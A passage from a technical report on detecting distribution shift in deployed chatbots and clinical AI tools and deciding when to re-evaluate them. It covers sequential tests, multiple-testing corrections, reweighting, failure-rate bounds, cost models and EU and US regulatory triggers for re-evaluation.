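An ordinary conformal martingale also reacts to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by weighting earlier cases according to an estimate of how much more common such inputs have become. A mild input shift then produces evenly spread p-values and no alarm. An alarm points to a concept shift or to inputs so unfamiliar that weighting can't account for them, and the method is designed to distinguish the two. Detecting a concept shift requires knowing the correct outputs, and the limit on false alarms depends on how well the monitor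 estimates the weights.

### Raising an alarm only when risk rises

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply sequential testing to the failure rate itself. They calculate an upper confidence limit on R_P from the pre-release tests. As labelled cases arrive from deployment, they update a lower confidence limit on R_Q that is valid simultaneously at all times. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower limit on R_Q exceeds the upper limit on R_P plus the tolerance ε.

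Suppose a chatbot fails 2.8% of 5,000 tests, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about 3.3%, and the tolerance is one percentage point. The monitor then has to show that the failure rate exceeds 4.3%. If the true rate has risen to 6%, this takes about 1,200 labelled responses on average, even with the best possible bet. Rare failures require far more, nearly 800,000 to show that a known rate of 1 in 100,000 has doubled.

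Dolin and colleagues propose testing for a drop in performance only after another test has found a change in the data. This saves labels, but the first test limits the power of the whole procedure. If it misses half of the harmful shifts, the performance test never runs on those.

### Many features

A monitor that tests 20 independent features at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs. Daily runs would produce about 365 false alarms a year. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of features, so the monitor would test each feature at the 0.25% level.

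The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged features that have not really changed. It sorts the p-values of K features from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than its rank times 0.05/K, and flags that feature and every feature before it. This works if the tests are independent, or positively dependent in a particular way.

In Ba's example with 50 features, Benjamini–Hochberg flags six and Bonferroni flags five, not one as Ba says, because five of the listed p-values are below Bonferroni's limit of 0.001. Ba also reports a simulation with 20 features, five of which had shifted, where Bonferroni found 61% of the shifted features and Benjamini–Hochberg found 91%. But with a KL divergence of 0.05 and 1,000 cases in each sample, the chi-square theory implies that even Bonferroni should find more than 99%. Benjamini–Hochberg does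 find more shifted features when shifts are hard to detect, but this simulation is poor evidence of how many more.

Features that bear directly on safety can have their own share of the allowed false alarm rate. For example, a developer who allows a 5% false alarm rate overall could reserve half of it for three harm categories and divide the rest among the other 17 features. Each harm category then gets 0.83%, instead of the 0.25% it would get from an even split.

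### Repeat users and seasonal cycles

All the formulas above treat prompts as independent, but one user's prompts tend to resemble each other. Suppose each user sends 20 prompts, and the correlation between two prompts from the same user is 0.2 for every category. The variance of each category's share is then 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be if prompts were independent, so 1,000 prompts carry as much information as about 208 independent ones. If the two samples come from different users, a ten-bin PSI test calibrated for a 5% false alarm rate with independent prompts has a false alarm rate of about 94%.

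Dividing the test statistic by 4.8 roughly corrects this. The developer can instead keep one prompt per user, or run a permutation test that shuffles whole users. If events such as exams or news stories make prompts from the same day resemble each other, the developer should treat the day as the unit. CUSUM and betting tests have the same problem, and one fix is to give them a single result per day, scaled by the variation between ordinary days. If one day's result helps predict the next day's, blocks longer than a day are safer.

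As with weekdays and weekends, the reference should come from the same part of the seasonal cycle as the data being monitored. If homework makes up 12% of prompts every August and 20% every September, a monitor with an August reference will raise an alarm each September. Comparing September with the previous September avoids this, but a developer with only one year of data can't tell how much the share normally varies between Septembers. Another approach is to forecast the share from the calendar and run CUSUM on the forecast error.

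A seasonal adjustment can also hide a shift that matters. If the developer tested the chatbot only on August's mix of prompts, its failure rate may be higher every September, even when traffic matches the forecast. The developer therefore needs to separately compare September's traffic with the test prompts, without the seasonal adjustment.

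## Deciding whether and what to re-evaluate

### From an alarm to a cause

After an alarm, a logging fault is the easiest explanation to check. The developer can count records, missing values and duplicates, look for changed filters, and run stored prompts from the reference period through the current pipeline. If the new features differ from the stored ones, the pipeline has changed, and the developer has to recompute the reference features before comparing anything.

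If the fault affects only the log, repairing it is enough. If the fault changes the model's inputs, as the broken database join did in the music-streaming example, repairing it may remove the need for new tests, but someone should still review the decisions the model made while the fault was present.

If the data are sound, the next step is to find what changed. Listing each category's old and new shares is usually the quickest way. When the comparison uses embeddings, a reviewer can read the prompts that the MMD witness function or a trained classifier scores as most typical of the new traffic.

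Finding the groups for which the model now performs worse is harder. Dolin and colleagues treat this as a search for the subgroup with the largest drop in performance, among all subgroups above a minimum size, and list it as an open problem. Part of the difficulty is that some subgroups will look worse by chance. With 50 subgroups, 100 graded cases from each before and after release, and a constant failure rate of 5%, the largest apparent rise would average about seven percentage points. The developer should therefore confirm any finding on fresh cases.

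The developer then checks whether the existing tests cover the kinds of prompts that have become more common. In shift C of the five-level example, level 5 grows, but a suite of 1,000 tests has only ten at that level. Category names can also hide gaps, since fifty "medical" tests may all be about symptoms when the new prompts are about drug doses.

Finally, grading a small sample of live responses shows whether the old failure rates still hold. The sample should include categories that haven't grown, because a concept shift can raise their failure rates without changing their shares. Changes in failure rates can also cancel out in the average. If the failure rate on Spanish prompts rises from 4% to 8% while the rate on equally common English prompts falls from 4% to zero, the overall rate stays at 4%. Dolin and colleagues propose recording whether the model was correct in each case, then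 running a two-sample test on that indicator and the input features together, which can detect such changes.

| What the checks show | Response |
|---|---|
| The log is faulty | Repair it and recompute the distance |
| Well-tested categories have changed in size but not in failure rate | Reweight the old results |
| A category with few or no tests has grown | Add tests there, then reweight |
| Failure rates have changed in many categories, or the system has changed substantially | Repeat the full evaluation |

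If only the users have changed, the developer needs new test questions, because the unchanged model will give much the same answers to the old ones.

### Reweighting and effective sample size

Reweighting, or importance weighting, counts each test result q/p times. In shift C, the weights are 0.875 at level 1, 1 at levels 2 to 4, and 6 at level 5. These weights give the same 3.90% failure rate as before.

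Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. If outcomes varied equally at every level, the variance of the weighted average would be proportional to the average squared weight. That average is 1 + χ²(Q‖P), which gives the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + χ²(Q‖P)),

which is roughly the number of fresh cases from Q that would give an equally precise estimate. For shift C and 1,000 tests, it is 1,000/1.256, or about 796.

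That figure is too optimistic here because outcomes vary most at level 5, where the weights are largest. The result depends mainly on the ten tests at that level. If the chatbot failed four of them, the 95% confidence interval for its level 5 failure rate runs from 12% to 74%. Even if the rates at the other levels were known exactly, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2.2% to 5.9%. When the uncertainty at every level is included, the overall rate has a standard error of about 1.0 percentage point, the same as a random sample of about 370 live responses would give.

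Adding 100 tests at level 5 would cut the standard error to about 0.47 points. Replacing all 1,000 tests with new ones in the same proportions as the new traffic would cut it only to 0.54 points. For a fixed number of tests, the standard error is smallest when the number at each level is proportional to q√(ℓ(1 − ℓ)), the level's share of new traffic times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Level 5 would then get about 21% of the tests, although it makes up only 6% of traffic.

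Reweighting can't help with a category that was never tested, such as level 6 in shift D, because there are no results to weight. The usual estimate of effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², doesn't reveal this problem. For shift D it is 999.8 out of 1,000, because all the existing tests have weights close to 1. The average weight is more informative. It is 0.99 instead of 1, and the missing 0.01 is the share of traffic at level 6.

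### Ruling out rare failures

If a model's true failure rate is r, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − r)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives

r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

If 300 tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 tests without a failure. For n tests, the upper limit is about 3/n with no failures, 4.7/n with one, and 6.3/n with two.

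The rule assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3.75/n. A grader that wrongly flags 0.1% of good responses would produce about 300 false reports in 300,000 responses, and people would have to check them.

Testing a suspect category directly takes far fewer cases than randomly sampling live traffic. Level 6 accounts for 1% of traffic in shift D, so 300 tests there without a failure would show that it adds less than about 0.01 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A random sample would need 30,000 responses without a failure to limit the overall rate to 0.01%, although it would also cover every other category.

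The choice of null hypothesis determines what a small sample can show. Besides the test for a drop in performance described earlier, Dolin and colleagues propose a test against a fixed minimum standard, which keeps a slow decline from going unnoticed. If a developer compares each version only with the one before and tolerates a loss of one percentage point each time, performance can fall five points over five updates without triggering an alarm.

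However, the null hypothesis in both tests is that performance is acceptable. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 2%, the true rate is 6%, and the developer grades 50 responses. The chatbot would pass a test at the 5% significance level about 65% of the time. A pass therefore doesn't demonstrate sustained performance, although Dolin and colleagues present their tests partly as a way to do so. A developer who wants to justify skipping a re-evaluation should reverse the null hypothesis and assume that the failure rate is too high until there is enough evidence that it isn't. For a limit of 2% and the same significance level, that takes at least 149 graded responses, even if none of them are failures.

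### Comparing the costs

Re-evaluation is worthwhile if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent:

cost of re-evaluating < h × a × L,

where h is the probability that the shift is harmful, L is the cost of the extra failures before the next planned evaluation, and a is the share of that cost that re-evaluating now would prevent.

For example, shift C adds 19,500 failures a week to a service that gives a million responses a week. At 50 cents per failure, that costs $78,000 over eight weeks. Suppose the developer has received an alarm, thinks one alarm in five reflects a shift this harmful, and expects a re-evaluation to prevent half the cost. Re-evaluating is then worth 0.2 × 0.5 × $78,000 = $7,800, so a full evaluation costing $20,000 is not justified.

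Grading 100 responses for $500 may still be worthwhile. If the results raise the probability of harm to 90%, the expected benefit of a full evaluation rises to $35,100, and the developer should run it. Starting with the cheap checks therefore makes sense.

The calculation is different for rare but severe failures. One extra failure per 100,000 responses would add 80 failures over the same eight weeks. At $10,000 each, they would cost $800,000, so even a 5% probability of harm would justify spending $20,000. Grading 100 random responses would reveal almost nothing about such a rare failure, so the developer should go straight to targeted tests.

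The harm from a failure is the hardest quantity to estimate. Users bear much of that harm while the developer pays for the tests, so a developer that counts only its own losses will test too rarely.

### The case for measuring failures directly

Distance does not reliably predict failure, so a developer could instead grade a random sample of live responses every week. With 1,000 graded responses a week and a known baseline of 1.95%, a test at the 5% level has about a 97% chance of detecting shift C in the first week. A PSI monitor with a cut-off of 0.10 would miss shift C even with unlimited data. The test on graded responses would also not flag shift B, which is harmless, and it could detect a concept shift if the graders know the current correct answers.

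The main reply is that labels are often late, expensive or missing. In medicine, the true outcome may take months to appear. Dolin and colleagues discuss substitutes such as billing codes, or readmission within 30 days in place of a 90-day outcome, but warn that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time. The reply is weaker for chatbots, because a grader model can judge most responses within seconds. It still applies when nobody can tell from the conversation whether the chatbot was right, as with some medical advice.

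Developers can also detect a new use before they see its failures. Suppose 0.5% of prompts are of a new kind on which the chatbot fails 10% of the time. A random sample of 1,000 responses will contain about five responses to such prompts, with a 61% chance that none is a failure. An automatic classifier run on 100,000 prompts would find about 500 of the new kind, enough for a targeted test.

The two approaches can share a grading budget. Most of it could go to a random sample, which estimates the overall failure rate, and the rest to the kinds of prompts that have grown most. Dolin and colleagues also suggest labelling the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. That should find failures faster, but the failure rate among those cases will overstate the overall rate unless the developer corrects for how they were chosen.

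Many clinical tools may have no monitoring plan. Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found post-deployment surveillance plans for only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The review was about gaps in reporting, so some companies may have plans they did not publish.

### Testing on a schedule

Another option is to repeat the evaluation at fixed intervals. A schedule needs no threshold, is easy to audit and doesn't depend on the monitor detecting a shift. However, a harmful shift lasts half an interval on average before the next evaluation.

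Rao and colleagues list the right interval as an open question, but a simple model shows what it depends on. Let c be the cost of an evaluation, λ the number of harmful shifts per year, and H the yearly cost of an undetected shift. If every evaluation finds and ends any harmful shift, testing every T years costs c/T for the evaluations and λHT/2 for the failures. The total is lowest when

T = √(2c/(λH)).

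If each evaluation costs $20,000 and there are two harmful shifts a year, each costing $9,750 a week like shift C, the best interval between evaluations is about ten weeks. If a monitor caught 80% of harmful shifts immediately, scheduled evaluations would have to catch only 0.4 a year, and the best interval would rise to about 23 weeks. A monitor that raises few false alarms can therefore reduce the number of scheduled evaluations, but not replace them. The remaining evaluations need up-to-date questions and answers, or they will miss the same concept shifts that the monitor misses.

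### What current rules require

The main EU and US rules differ in what prompts a new evaluation, and none of them prescribes a statistical distance or a threshold for drift.

| Rule | Applies to | What prompts a new evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk systems | A substantial modification of the system |
| EU code of practice | The most capable general-purpose models | Material changes in the model or its use, or elapsed time |
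| FDA change control plans | Medical devices | Each planned modification |
| US bank guidance | Models at large banks, except generative and agentic AI | The bank's own policy and performance thresholds |

The AI Act's current rules on monitoring after release, given on the European Commission's *Article 72* page, require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. The article leaves the choice of measure to the provider. The original text, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter IX* page, required the Commission to adopt a detailed template for monitoring plans by February 2026. The amended article requires guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

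Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, lists the monitoring duty as in force since 2 August 2026. But under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the requirements that providers must monitor against apply only from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the duty probably has little practical effect before then. Systems already on the market by those dates generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Article 43 likewise requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. A change in users alone would not normally count as either a significant design change or a substantial modification.

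The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models comes closer to treating distribution shift as a trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces its safety rules. Companies that sign the code run lighter evaluations at trigger points they choose, based for instance on time, training compute or user access. Monitoring results can lead to a wider or full assessment. Measure 7.6 also calls for a new assessment if the model's use changes materially or if new developments undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations, meaning how well their results carry over to real use. With some exceptions, signatories must also reassess their most capable models every six months. They may reuse any parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate, and evidence that the relevant traffic hasn't changed could help justify doing so.

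Companies' own triggers for re-evaluation may cover only changes to the model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's were a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) or six months of fine-tuning. A large change in what users asked would have met neither condition.

The FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, in which a manufacturer describes future modifications to a device, how it will test them, and their likely benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. Drift may prompt a planned retraining, but the modification triggers the testing. If patients change and the device stays the same, the plan may require nothing. Dolin and colleagues argue against models that keep learning in use, partly because regulators need reproducible versions.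 After each update, the previous test results would also describe an older version.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, comes closest to describing drift. It recommends monitoring whether a model still performs as expected, given possible changes in products, clients, market conditions or the relevance of the data, and considering further analysis when a bank extends a model to a new use. But the guidance is not enforceable, and it leaves the thresholds to the bank, so the PSI cut-offs of 0.10 and 0.25 are industry custom. It also leaves the timing to the bank, whereas the 2011 guidance it replaced called for a review of each model at least once a year. According to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the regulators have so far promised only a request for information on generative AI, which the guidance excludes.
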